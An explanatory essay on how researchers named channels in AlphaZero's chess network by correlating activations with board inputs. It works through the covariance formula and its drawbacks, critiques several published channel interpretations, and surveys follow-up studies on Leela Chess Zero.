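# Naming AlphaZero's channels by correlating them with the board

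## AlphaZero's board input and the channels inside its network

AlphaZero is a program that plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, built by DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a world-champion program, without losing. Stockfish at that time judged positions with features that people had written by hand. AlphaZero started with the rules of the game and a neural network with random weights, and it improved by playing against itself, including 44 million games of chess.

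AlphaZero combines a network with a tree search. The network takes a position and returns a policy (a probability for every possible move) and a value (a number between −1 and 1 that estimates how the game will end for the player to move). The search follows lines of play from the current position, runs the network on the positions it reaches, and plays the move it has tried most often. Training adjusts the network so that the policy better matches how often the search tried each move and the value better matches the results of the games.

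None of this shows what the network has learned about chess. A team from DeepMind and Google Brain that included former world champion Vladimir Kramnik looked for human chess concepts inside it in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). In one method, they picked a single number inside the network, measured over many positions how it varies with the presence of each piece on each square, and drew the result as a chessboard. Some of the pictures resemble patterns that chess players have a word for, such as two central pawns facing each other, and a reader may be inclined to use that word to name what this part of the network detects. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), a study of a different chess network, counts the 2021 paper among the first in chess interpretability. It also explains that AlphaZero suits this purpose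 because it never trained on human games, so a human concept inside it cannot have come from imitation.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues studied only AlphaZero's network, not its search. In the journal version of their work, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), they warn that the move the network rates highest is not necessarily the one AlphaZero would play after searching. A name for part of the network therefore describes something the network computes about a position before the search. The team did not release the network's weights, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurements on the same network.

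### The board as 119 planes

The network's input is an 8×8×119 block of 7,616 numbers. It consists of 119 planes, each the size of the board, with one number per square. The first twelve planes hold the current position, six for the pieces of the player to move and six for the opponent's, with one plane per type of piece. The plane for "my knights" has a 1 on every square where the player to move has a knight and a 0 everywhere else. At the start of a game, these twelve planes contain 32 ones and 736 zeros.

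Two more planes record whether the position has occurred before, because repetition can lead to a draw. That makes fourteen planes for one position. The input also includes fourteen for each of the seven previous positions, filled with zeros where the game had not yet begun. The last seven planes hold facts that don't depend on the square, so each has the same number on all 64 squares. They give the colour of the player to move, the number of moves played, four castling rights, and the number of moves without progress, which matters for another drawing rule. The total is 14×8 + 7 = 119 planes. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) points out that the counters are entered directly as numbers, unlike the zeros and ones used for the pieces. AlphaZero's Go input has only 17 planes, each 19×19.

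AlphaZero's input shows the board from the perspective of the player to move. When Black is to move, the encoding rotates the board by 180 degrees, so Black's king on e8 lands on d1 and Black's queen on d8 lands on e1, whereas White's king and queen start on e1 and d1. After castling kingside, the king of the player to move is on g1 for White and on b1 for Black. Similarly, "e4" inside the network means the real e4 when White is to move and the real d5 when Black is. Averaging over positions with both colours to move therefore mixes the two orientations.

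### Convolutions and residual blocks

The network first applies a convolution to the planes. The convolution has 256 filters, each with 1,071 weights, one for every square of a 3×3 window in each of the 119 planes. For each filter, the network centres the window on a square, multiplies every input number in the window by its weight, and adds up the products. It does this for all 64 squares with the same weights, counting anything beyond the edge of the board as zero, so each filter produces a new 8×8 grid. A normalisation step then rescales and shifts the numbers, and a rectifier (ReLU) replaces every negative number with zero.

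An invented filter shows how this can pick out a pattern. It has a weight of 1 for "my pawns" at the centre of the window, a weight of 1 for "opponent's pawns" on the square directly ahead, and 0 for everything else, and its shift is −1. With my pawn on e4 and an opponent's pawn on e5, the result at e4 is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. With only one of the pawns it is 0, and with neither it is −1, which the rectifier turns into 0. So this filter's grid has a 1 wherever my pawn has an opponent's pawn directly ahead of it, and 0 elsewhere. A real filter has 1,071 weights that nobody chose, and the pattern it picks out may not have a name.

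After the first convolution come 19 residual blocks, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *AlphaZero*. (Some accounts speak of 20 blocks.) Write z^l for all the numbers that come out of layer l, where layer 1 follows the first convolution and layers 2 to 20 each follow a block. Then, for every layer after the first,

z^l = ReLU(z^(l−1) + g(z^(l−1))).

Here g stands for two further 3×3 convolutions with a ReLU between them. The block adds the output of g, a correction, to the block's input. The first convolution cannot work this way because it turns 119 planes into 256 grids, so its input and output have different shapes. The journal version of McGrath and colleagues' paper omits the outer ReLU from the formula. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) on AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from which AlphaZero descends, list that ReLU after the addition.

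The network also caps activations at 15, so every number in z^l lies between 0 and 15. If a number is 12 and the next block's correction is +6, the result is 15 rather than 18. If the correction is −20, the result is 0. A block can therefore erase what earlier blocks computed, and a number need not represent the same thing from one layer to the next.

The convolutions in the chess network have about 22.7 million weights. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) says that a network trained for one of the games plays the others badly. Two chess networks can also differ a good deal. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero several times from different random starts and looked at a well-known choice for Black in the Ruy Lopez opening. One network gave 3…Nf6 a probability of 5.5%, and another gave it 92.8%. The filters also start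 out random, so the 40th filter of one training run has no particular relation to the 40th of the next.

### Channels and units

Each layer outputs 256 grids of 8×8 numbers, and each grid is called a channel. A unit is one channel at one square in one layer, and its activation is the value it takes for a given position. Each layer has 8×8×256 = 16,384 units, so all twenty layers together have 5,120 channels and 327,680 units.

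The published board pictures describe individual units, but people tend to attach the names they read off them to whole channels. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* shows pictures for units it writes as (5, 4, c), meaning fifth file, fourth rank, channel c, so the square is always e4. Each picture is evidence about only one of the channel's 64 units. Applying the name to the whole channel is a further inference, and how safe it is depends on the layer.

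Naming a channel this way also requires some argument that the unit at (5, 4) has anything to do with e4. The main reason to think it does is that the residual block adds the correction at e4 to the old number at e4, so whatever a layer has computed about a square stays on that square unless a convolution moves it. The output is also organised by square. The policy is a stack of 73 planes of 8×8, in which the square gives the moving piece's starting position and the plane gives how it moves. McGrath and colleagues describe the last steps towards this output as 1×1 convolutions, which combine the channels at one square without using its neighbours. The raw scores for moving a piece from e4 therefore depend on the 256 units at e4 in layer 20 and on nothing else in that layer, so any information that affects those scores must have reached e4 by then.

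Still, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* treats this alignment as something the architecture favours but does not enforce. In the middle layers, a filter whose only nonzero weight is on the left-hand neighbour can shift a whole grid one file to the right, and a later filter can shift it back. Between those two layers, the unit at e4 would hold information about d4.

### How far a unit reaches

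A unit can only respond to squares that feed into it, and these make up its receptive field. Each 3×3 convolution combines a square with its immediate neighbours, so it extends the field by one square in every direction. Layer 1 has one convolution and each later layer adds two, so by layer l there have been 1 + 2(l−1) = 2l − 1 convolutions, and the field reaches 2l − 1 squares in every direction.

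| Layer | Reach in each direction | Window | Squares of the board within reach of e4 | Squares within reach of a1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3×3 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 7×7 | 49 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 11×11 | 64 | 36 |
| 4 | 7 | 15×15 | 64 | 64 |

In layer 2, the unit at e4 can receive input from every square except those on the a-file and the eighth rank. In layer 3 it can receive input from the whole board. In layer 4 every unit can, because input can reach it from seven steps away, the distance between opposite corners. The Chess Programming Wiki states that every square is connected to every other after four convolutions, but this is true only of the four central squares, and a corner square needs seven.

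A layer-1 unit at e4 depends on only nine squares but on all 119 planes at those squares, so it can respond to whether a knight stood on one of them three positions ago or whether Black may still castle. The number of squares that can affect a unit grows faster in Leela Chess Zero, an open program largely based on AlphaZero's design. It adds "squeeze-and-excitation" layers, which average each channel over the whole board and use the averages to rescale the channels, so any square can affect any unit after a single block.

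The growing windows in AlphaZero also limit how far a name found at e4 applies to the rest of its channel. All squares share the same weights, so two units in a channel compute the same function of their surroundings as long as neither window runs off the board. In layer 1 the window stays on the board at 36 squares, all but the rim. In layer 2 it does so at only four (d4, e4, d5 and e5), and from layer 3 on it is wider than the board. The name may still fit the other squares of a deep channel, but the architecture no longer guarantees it, so each square has to be checked. Treating squares differently is also useful in chess. Silver and colleagues note that shared weights suit Go, whose rules are the same all over the board, better than chess, where a pawn may advance two squares only from its second rank. Apart from hints in the arrangement of the pieces, a convolution can distinguish ranks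 only by the edge of the board.

### What "detecting" would mean

To find out how the network uses a unit, and not just what the unit could respond to, researchers change activations and measure how the output changes, often through ablation or activation patching. Ablation sets a unit or channel to zero, or to its average over many inputs; *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of such methods, describes both variants. Activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, replaces activations from one input with those from another, such as a position that differs by a single pawn.

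The 2021 pictures come from observing how activations and pieces vary together, without any such interference. The paper uses the term "feature detector" for what some of the units seem to be, which could mean several things of very different strength. It could mean that the unit tends to be higher when the pattern is on the board. It could also mean that the unit is active when the pattern is present and silent when it is not. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) tests something closer to this second meaning when it writes a rule for a pattern and counts how often the rule and the activation agree. Or it could mean that later layers depend on the unit for the information that the pattern is present, so that ablating it would change the moves.

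A channel may not be the right thing to name. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) represents a concept in AlphaZero as a vector over a whole layer's activations, and any one channel may make up only a small part of that vector. If the activation at e4 in some channel rises whenever two pawns face each other in the centre, what else would have to be true for "opposing central pawns" to be the right name for that channel?

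## How an activation-input covariance map is computed and drawn

The evidence for a name like "opposing central pawns" is a covariance map, a drawing of 768 numbers that each relate one unit to one type of piece on one square. How well the map supports a name depends on what these numbers measure and how much of that information the drawing shows.

### The formula and how to estimate it

Take one unit and one entry of the board input, such as e4 in the plane for "my pawns". Let z be the unit's activation in a position, and let x be the input entry: 1 if the player to move has a pawn on e4, and 0 otherwise. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* defines the activation-input covariance as

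cov(z, x) = E[zx] − E[z]E[x],

where E stands for the average over many positions. If the activation had nothing to do with the pawn, E[zx] would equal E[z]E[x] and the covariance would be zero. It is positive if the unit tends to be higher when the pawn is there, and negative if it tends to be lower.

Suppose the pawn is on e4 in three of ten positions. The unit's activations are 2, 3 and 4 in those three positions and 1 in each of the other seven. Then E[zx] = 9/10 = 0.9, E[z] = 16/10 = 1.6 and E[x] = 0.3, so the covariance is 0.9 − 1.6 × 0.3 = 0.42.

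The DeepMind and Google Brain team used only the fully trained network and ran it on 1.4 million positions picked at random from grandmaster games. One pass through the network gives every unit's activation for a position. Storing all the activations would take about 92 gigabytes per layer at four bytes per number, but a program can keep running totals instead. These are the sum of each unit's activations, the number of positions in which each piece stands on each square, and, for each unit, piece and square, the sum of the unit's activations over the positions where that piece is on that square. Dividing these totals by the number of positions gives E[z], E[x] and E[zx].

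Pairing each of the 768 piece inputs with each of a layer's 16,384 units gives about 12.6 million pairs per layer and about 250 million in the whole network. A position has at most 32 pieces, so at most 32 of the piece inputs are 1 and the program can skip the rest. The paper defines the covariance over all 7,616 input numbers, not only the piece inputs, which gives about 125 million pairs per layer. This is manageable because the chess input is small; a 224×224 colour photograph has about twenty times as many numbers.

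AlphaZero learned from its own games, but these positions come from human games. Both averages in the formula depend on which positions people reach, so a different collection of games would give a different map of the same network.

### Why the team did not use gradients

The gradient is a more common way to relate a unit to its inputs. It measures how fast the activation would change if an input increased very slightly. The 2021 paper objects that nearly all of AlphaZero's inputs are either 0 or 1. For a square without a knight, the gradient describes the effect of raising the knight input from 0 to something like 0.001, but the network has never received a fractional value for a knight.

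Gradients also depend heavily on the position. The invented filter for two opposing pawns has a sum of −1 before the rectifier when neither pawn is on the board. A slight increase in either input leaves the sum below zero, so both gradients are 0 and the filter seems unresponsive to pawns. When both pawns are on the board, both gradients are 1. *Deep Synoptic Monte Carlo Planning in Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (2021), a paper on a chess variant in which players cannot see the opponent's pieces, likewise warns that gradients give only local information.

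I don't think this rules gradients out, though, and neither does the literature.

 

*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) discusses the problem that 0/1 inputs pose for integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one. One workaround is to let a 0/1 input jump from one value to the other partway along the path. Another is to treat the input as if it could take any value between 0 and 1, which the paper concludes is both the simplest option and the best. The blind-chess paper also uses gradients, averaging their sizes over many examples and over the course of training.

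Covariance needs none of these workarounds because it uses only real positions, but it mixes facts about the network with facts about chess games. A gradient at a given position depends only on the network, whereas a covariance can be large for a piece that the unit cannot receive input from, if that piece often appears together with one that affects the unit.

### What the covariance means for a piece

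For an input that is only ever 0 or 1, the formula takes a simpler form. Let p be the share of positions in which the piece is on the square, m₁ the unit's mean activation in those positions, and m₀ its mean activation in all the others. The product zx equals z when the piece is there and 0 when it isn't, so E[zx] = p·m₁. The overall mean is E[z] = p·m₁ + (1−p)·m₀, and E[x] = p. Therefore

cov(z, x) = p·m₁ − p·(p·m₁ + (1−p)·m₀) = p(1−p)(m₁ − m₀).

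The covariance is the mean activation with the piece minus the mean activation without it, multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of positions that have the piece. In the ten positions above, p is 0.3 and the means are 3 and 1, so the covariance is again 0.3 × 0.7 × (3 − 1) = 0.42.

The weight p(1−p) is largest, at 0.25, for a piece that is present half the time, and shrinks towards zero for pieces that are almost never or almost always there. Suppose the same unit's mean activation is higher by 8 when an opponent's bishop is on g4, but the bishop is there in only 1% of positions. Its covariance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 8 = 0.079. The difference in activation is four times as large for the bishop as for the pawn, yet the map draws the bishop at 19% of the pawn's strength. Since activations cannot exceed 15, no piece present in only 1% of positions could reach more than 35% of the pawn's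 strength.

The same formula gives the largest possible covariance. The 2021 paper states a range of −15 to 15, which is correct but loose. The weight is at most 0.25 and the difference in means at most 15, so the covariance lies between −3.75 and 3.75. It reaches 3.75 only if the piece is present in exactly half the positions and the unit is at 15 in all of those and at 0 in the rest. A covariance of 0.42 is therefore 11% of the possible maximum, not 3%. (The paper attributes the cap of 15 to "gradient clipping", a technique that limits updates during training, but its own description of the network says that the cap applies to activations.)

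### Covariance, correlation and the difference in means

The paper often calls its numbers correlations, but a correlation is a covariance divided by the standard deviations of both quantities. The standard deviation of a 0/1 input is √(p(1−p)), so

correlation = √(p(1−p)) × (m₁ − m₀) / (standard deviation of z).

The piece's frequency still matters, but less. If the unit's standard deviation is 2, the three measures compare as follows for the pawn and the bishop.

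| Measure | Pawn on e4 (30% of positions, difference 2) | Bishop on g4 (1% of positions, difference 8) | Bishop relative to pawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | 0.42 | 0.079 | 19% |
| Correlation | 0.46 | 0.40 | 87% |
| Difference in means | 2 | 8 | 400% |

The pawn's correlation with the unit is only slightly higher than the bishop's, and the bishop's would be higher if its difference in means were above about 9.2. The bishop's difference in means is already much larger than the pawn's. Someone reading the covariance map would probably name the unit after the pawn and might overlook the bishop, while someone reading a map of differences in means would probably name it after the bishop.

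Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 scores for how well a description fits a unit in vision and language networks, to find which can be trusted for this kind of work. In one test they deleted half of a description's correct labels at random, which makes the description too narrow. In another they added as many random labels as there were correct ones, which makes it too broad. A good score should fall in both tests. Correlation fell for more than 99% of units in each, while the difference in means fell for only about 60% of units when labels were missing. Correlation also had the best average rank when they tested the scores on units whose correct description they knew.

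Covariance was not among the 18 scores, but the same tests are easy to run on it by hand. For example, a unit might have an activation of 8 in exactly the 1% of positions that contain some pattern, and 0 everywhere else.

| Positions that carry the label | Difference in means | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the right 1% | 8 | 0.0792 | 1 |
| A random half of them | 7.96 | 0.0396 | 0.71 |
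| All of them and as many wrong ones | 4 | 0.0784 | 0.70 |

The difference in means barely changes when half the labels are missing, and covariance barely changes when half the labels are wrong. On a map, a piece that is present whenever this unit is active, and in just as many positions where it is silent, would look 99% as solid as a piece that matches the unit exactly. Covariance is therefore a poor guide to whether a name is too broad, and correlation would have been better for that purpose.

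Covariance does handle very rare pieces better than the difference in means. Suppose a piece stands on some square in only 14 of the 1.4 million positions, all from one game, and the unit happens to be at 15 in that game and near 0 otherwise. The difference in means would be close to 15, so the piece would dominate a map of such differences. The covariance would be at most 0.00015, which would be invisible next to the pawn's 0.42.

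Sampling error is probably small for more common pieces. If all 1.4 million positions were independent, the standard error of the bishop's covariance of 0.079 would be below 0.001. They may not be, since successive positions in a game are strongly correlated, which is the reason the 2021 paper gives for training on only about 30 positions per game. But even if only one position in a hundred counted as independent, the standard error would be about 0.007. The paper gives no error bars for its maps, so readers cannot check this for a particular unit.

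### Drawing the map

To draw a unit's map, the team took its covariances with the first twelve planes, which hold the current position. They set negative values to zero and divided the rest by the largest, so the maximum became 1. Then they drew all twelve planes on one board, using each value as the opacity of its piece. The example below applies these steps to the pawn and bishop from before and two more invented covariances.

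| Piece and square | Covariance | After removing negatives | Opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| My pawn on e4 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 100% |
| Opponent's pawn on e5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 71% |
| Opponent's bishop on g4 | 0.079 | 0.079 | 19% |
| My knight on e4 | −0.15 | 0 | 0% |

If several piece types have positive covariances on the same square, their symbols are drawn on top of each other. A square can hold only one piece, so a bishop drawn over a queen means that the unit's activation tends to be higher when either piece is there.

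The maps keep the input's orientation and always draw the pieces of the player to move in white, so a white king on b1 may be Black's king after castling kingside. Pieces that belong to one wing can therefore appear in two places, with their frequency split between the two.

A piece's opacity also doesn't measure how much weight the unit gives it. The filter for two opposing pawns, for example, has an activation of 1 when both pawns are there and 0 otherwise. Suppose my pawn is on e4 in 30% of positions, the opponent's pawn is on e5 in 20%, and both are there in 10%. The covariance with my pawn is 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.07, and with the opponent's pawn it is 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.08. The activation depends on both pawns equally, but my pawn is drawn at 88% of the other's opacity, entirely because it is on its square more often.

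### What the drawing leaves out

Removing the negative values hides every piece whose absence goes with a high activation. For example, a unit might be active when e4 is empty. The input has no plane for empty squares, so this shows up as negative covariances with all the pieces that could stand on e4, and the drawing leaves them out. A weak positive covariance with my pawn on e2 may remain, because a pawn that is still on e2 has not moved to e4. If this is the largest value left, the scaling makes it a fully solid pawn, and a reader would name the unit after a pawn on e2. A second board for the negative values would prevent this mistake.

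The scaling also hides how strong the covariances are. Two units produce the same picture if their covariances are in the same proportions, even if one unit's are a hundred times larger. This removes some of the protection that covariance gives against accidents in the sample. If a unit is at 10 in just 14 of the 1.4 million positions and at 0 in all others, none of its covariances can exceed 0.0001, but the largest is still drawn as a solid piece. The map would show little more than what those 14 positions have in common, and they might all come from one game. Printing the largest covariance next to each board would expose such cases.

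The map shows only the twelve piece planes for the current position, which hold 768 of the 7,616 input numbers, about a tenth. It omits everything else, including the earlier positions and the castling rights. A unit that responds to the right to castle kingside would still produce a plausible map, because this right requires the king and a rook to be on their starting squares. The map would show a king on e1 and a rook on h1 from positions with White to move, and a king on d1 and a rook on a1 from positions with Black to move. A reader could not tell from the map that the unit tracks the right to castle and not the pieces themselves.

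Units that respond to a piece having just moved are harder still. They would be useful for en passant, the rule that a pawn that advances two squares can be captured as if it had advanced only one, but only on the next move. AlphaZero's input has no plane for this right, so the network has to compare the current position with the previous one.

Suppose the opponent has a knight on e4 in 2% of current positions and in 2% of the positions one step earlier. In a quarter of the current positions with a knight on e4, it has just arrived. One hypothetical unit has an activation of 8 whenever the knight is on e4, and another has an activation of 8 only when the knight has just arrived. A first-layer filter can compute the second unit with a weight of 8 for a knight on e4 now and −8 for a knight there one position earlier.

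| Unit | Covariance with the knight on e4 now | Covariance with the knight on e4 one position earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Active whenever the knight is on e4 | 0.157 | 0.117 |
| Active only when the knight has just arrived | 0.039 | −0.0008 |

If the knight on e4 has the largest covariance for both units, both maps show it at full opacity, and a reader would give the units the same name. The earlier plane distinguishes them. For the first unit, it would show the knight on e4 at 74% opacity. For the second, it would leave e4 blank and show the knight on the squares it tends to come from, such as f6.

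The number of such units in AlphaZero is unknown. The 2021 paper reports that adding a few earlier positions to the input improves performance only marginally, which suggests that the network does not depend on them much. The covariances with the earlier planes could help answer the question, but outsiders would need the unreleased weights, and the journal version of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* calls sharing them "technically infeasible". Researchers can compute the full set of covariances for chess networks whose weights are public. Part of the software they would need exists in *Chess Dimension Estimation*, a tutorial for the open-source tool tdhook, which reads a chess network's activations one channel and one square at a time.

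## What the maps showed in AlphaZero's chess network

The DeepMind and Google Brain team published sixty covariance maps, all for units at e4. Twenty show units in layer 1, and the other forty follow channels 10 and 8 from layer 1 to layer 20. Two units appear twice, so the maps cover 58 different units, about 1% of the 5,120 units at e4 and about one in 5,650 of all the units in the network. After layer 1, the maps cover only two of the 256 channels in each layer.

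### The first fifteen channels

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* begins with channels 1 to 15 of layer 1, a choice it describes as arbitrary. A channel's number is unrelated to its content, so these fifteen are as good a sample as fifteen chosen at random.

A layer-1 unit at e4 can receive input only from the nine squares between d3 and f5, and the covariances do cluster there. The text gives names to four of the fifteen units. It describes channel 8 as detecting an opponent's light-squared bishop in the centre, channel 10 as detecting opposing central pawns, and channel 15 as detecting a bishop. The most detailed description is of channel 6: a pawn on d3, a bishop on e3 and a knight on f3, with the other six squares of the window empty. (The map also contains rooks on a1 and a8, which the unit cannot receive input from. They are there because the pattern occurs mostly in certain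 openings.)

A first-layer filter can compute channel 6's pattern exactly, with a weight of 1 for each of the three pieces, −1 for any piece on the other six squares, and a shift of −2. The result is 3 − 2 = 1 when the whole pattern is present, and at most 0 if one piece is missing or one of the six squares is occupied. The published picture leaves out negative covariances, so a square looks blank whether a piece there lowers the activation or makes no difference. The picture therefore cannot show that the six squares have to be empty.

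In layer 1, a single filter produces the activation, so anyone who has the network can read off the weights and see more directly which pieces raise the activation and which lower it, regardless of what is common in grandmaster games. (For a piece that has not moved for a while, one has to add up its weights in the planes for the current and earlier positions.) The team had these weights, but the section on covariance reports only the maps.

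The rotation of the board for Black also affects what the names mean. "Light-squared" still applies, because turning the board by 180 degrees takes light squares to light squares. But the rotation does change which squares the pawns appear on. After 1.e4 e5 and a pair of knight moves, with White to move, the input has my pawn on e4 facing an opponent's pawn on e5. One move later, with Black to move, the same two pawns appear as my pawn on d4 facing an opponent's pawn on d5. Both pairs lie inside the window of the unit at e4. A unit for "opposing central pawns" might respond to both pairs or to only one. If it responds to only one, it would miss the same pawns every other move.

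### Units for pieces that move alike

The team then picked out channels that it says detect types of move. Their maps show two pieces overlapping on one square, either a bishop and a queen, which both move diagonally, or a rook and a queen, which both move along ranks and files. The paper describes channels 23 and 90 as detecting possible long-range diagonal moves from f3 and e4, and channels 33 and 92 as detecting when an opponent's piece on e5 can move horizontally or vertically across the board. Channel 91 combines a diagonal mover on d5 with a straight mover on e3.

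All five units are in layer 1, so their descriptions can be checked against the size of the window. For each unit, the table shows how many squares the piece in its description could reach in the relevant directions on an empty board, and how many of those squares are inside the unit's window.

| Channel | Pieces on the map | Square | Squares within the piece's reach | Of these, inside the window |
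|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | Bishop and queen | f3 | 11 | 2 |
| 90 | Bishop and queen | e4 | 13 | 4 |
| 33 and 92 | Opponent's rook and queen | e5 | 14 | 4 |
| 91 | Bishop and queen | d5 | 13 | 2 |
| 91 | Rook and queen | e3 | 14 | 4 |

Suppose the opponent has a rook on e5 and the rest of its rank and file is empty. The rook can move to 14 squares. If the opponent also has pieces on c5, g5, e6 and e2, the rook can move to only four squares (d5, f5, e4 and e3), but nothing inside the window has changed. If the earlier positions also match on the window's nine squares, and the counters and castling rights are the same, the unit has exactly the same activation in both cases, whatever its weights. Channels 33 and 92 can therefore register that an opponent's rook or queen is on e5, but not that it can cross the board. At most, they could register that the neighbouring squares are free, through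 negative weights whose effect the drawing would hide.

The paper's own results support this. It also uses matrix factorisation, which breaks a layer's activations into a small number of recurring patterns. One pattern from the first residual block shows diagonal moves of three squares or fewer, which is the farthest a unit can receive information from after one block. The paper concludes from this that the network needs several blocks to work out moves.

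"Opponent's rook or queen on e5" is a more modest label, but it still describes something the network had to learn. The input has separate planes for rooks and queens, and nothing in it marks them as similar. If a unit responds to both on the same square, the network has grouped them by how they move, which is a sensible first step towards computing their possible moves.

The paper contrasts these units with channel 15, which it says detects only the bishop. That contrast is weaker than it looks, because rare pieces appear faint on a map. If a unit responded equally to both pieces but the queen stood on the square a tenth as often as the bishop, the queen would have a tenth of the bishop's opacity, and a reader could easily miss it.

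Channels 33 and 92 also get the same description. They may be near-duplicates or differ in ways the pictures don't show, such as how they respond to earlier positions.

### The map that persists

Channel 10, the paper's example of a feature that the network keeps, has much the same map in all twenty layers. McGrath and colleagues take this as a sign that the network passes the feature on and reuses it. They point out that the policy has to assign probability to legal moves, so the network must keep information about where the pieces are through to its end. Opposing pawns would fit this explanation, since a pawn cannot advance when another stands directly in front of it.

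The maps are better evidence that the network passes information on than that it reuses it. If every block's correction to channel 10 at e4 were zero, the architecture would carry the activation unchanged from layer 1 to layer 20, whether or not any later layer used it. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* reports that information in the Go network Leela Zero also tends to stay in its channel and on its square.

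The maps also can't show whether the signal stays strong. Suppose each of the 19 blocks subtracts 20% of the activation. By layer 20, the activation and every covariance would have shrunk to 0.8¹⁹, or 1.4%, of their original size. The twenty maps would still be identical, because each is scaled to its own maximum.

Similar maps don't prove that the network copied the unit's activation from layer to layer. One block could erase it and a later block could compute something similar again. An easy check would be to correlate the unit's activation in layer 1 with its activation in layer 20 over the same positions. A correlation near 1 would be much better evidence of copying than twenty similar maps.

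### The map that changes

Channel 8 first correlates with an opponent's light-squared bishop in the centre. In later layers it correlates with an opponent's pawn on e4, and finally with a knight on c3, which the paper describes as attacking e4. The layer-1 unit could not have responded to that knight, because c3 is two files from e4, but units from layer 2 on could.

How a map can change like this follows from the formula for a residual block. As long as the sum of the old activation and the correction stays between 0 and 15, neither the rectifier nor the cap alters it, and covariances simply add up:

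cov(z^l, x) = cov(z^(l−1), x) + cov(g, x).

A single block can change the name a reader would give a unit. For example, if the covariances in one layer are 0.20 for the bishop and 0.05 for the pawn, and those of the next block's correction are −0.15 and +0.20, the new values are 0.05 and 0.25. The bishop drops from full opacity to 20%, while the pawn rises from 25% to full opacity.

The paper calls channel 8 an "evolving" feature detector, which suggests that each stage builds on the one before. All three stages might belong to one calculation about capturing an opponent's piece on e4. But the network might equally have no further use for information about the bishop and reuse the channel for something unrelated. The maps fit both explanations. Either way, the description "channel 8 detects a light-squared bishop" applies only to some layers.

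I would also want more evidence for "attacking e4". A knight on c3 attacks e4, but it also attacks seven other squares, and c3 is a common square for a knight in the opening. A knight can attack e4 from eight squares (c3, c5, d2, d6, f2, f6, g3 and g5). If the unit responds to the attack, its mean activation should be higher with a knight on any of them, other things being equal. If only a knight on c3 raises it, "knight on c3" is the better name.

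### How much the sample supports

The paper does not say how many units a person could name. The team could have made a rough estimate by trying to label all fifteen arbitrary channels and reporting how many they could not label. The closest thing to a count is for the units for types of move. McGrath and colleagues say there are a small number of these and show the first five they identified. If "first" means lowest channel number, channels 1 to 92 contain five, and at the same rate all 256 channels would contain about 14. The other examples were illustrations, so they show that units with readable maps exist but not how common they are.

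The team presents this part of its work as preliminary. In discussing matrix factorisation, it says an interpretation is definitive only after quantitative validation, ideally by intervening on the input. For a unit that supposedly detects opposing pawns, this would mean removing one pawn from many positions and measuring the drop in activation. Neither the matrix factorisation results nor the covariance maps meet this standard. The main text of the journal version keeps the probes and the matrix factorisation but omits the covariance maps.

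For comparison, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* had three chess players independently score ordinary neurons and sparse features (directions in activation space that are active on few inputs) from 1 to 5 for how consistent their activations were and how complex they were. Scores from several people include the cases where no clear name fits, though they don't prove that a name is right.

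### Attempts to repeat the work on open networks

Since DeepMind did not release AlphaZero's weights, others have turned to Leela Chess Zero, whose networks anyone can download. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, used a family of Leela networks with almost the same architecture as AlphaZero, including 20 residual blocks. They repeated the experiments with probes, simple models that predict a human concept from a layer's activations. On twelve versions of the network saved during training, they tested eight concepts, such as being in check or having doubled pawns, plus a control with random labels.

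The results closely resembled those for AlphaZero. The network first learned to represent whether it was in check, and soon afterwards whether either queen was under threat. Concepts about pawns were stronger in the early layers. The similarity is good evidence that the probe results were not peculiar to DeepMind's network. We can learn little from it about individual channels, because a probe can combine all of a layer's activations.

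Hammersborg and Strümke also produce pictures of the board that are not covariance maps. They train a copy of the chess network together with a second network that hides as many of the piece inputs as it can while the copy still predicts the original's moves. The pictures show how likely each input is to stay visible in a given position, so they describe the whole network rather than one unit. In a puzzle with checkmate in one move, the king about to be mated received surprisingly low importance. When Hammersborg and Strümke moved the king to a less usual square, its importance rose. They explain that the copy could guess where the king was from the pieces around it.

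More recent work mostly studies Leela networks that are transformers. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses one with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, which treats each square as a language model treats a word. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) used activation patching on Leela and found that activations on the target squares of certain future moves have an unusually large effect on the output. It also found that a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, and that activations tend to correspond to their squares in meaningful ways, which gives some support to naming units by their squares. But a transformer has no 3×3 window in its first layer, so the test used to correct the names of channels 33 and 92 could not be applied to it.

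*Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) prints whole channels from a network for crazyhouse, a variant in which players can put captured pieces back on the board. The pictures show activations after the first convolution and after the last block, but only for a single position.

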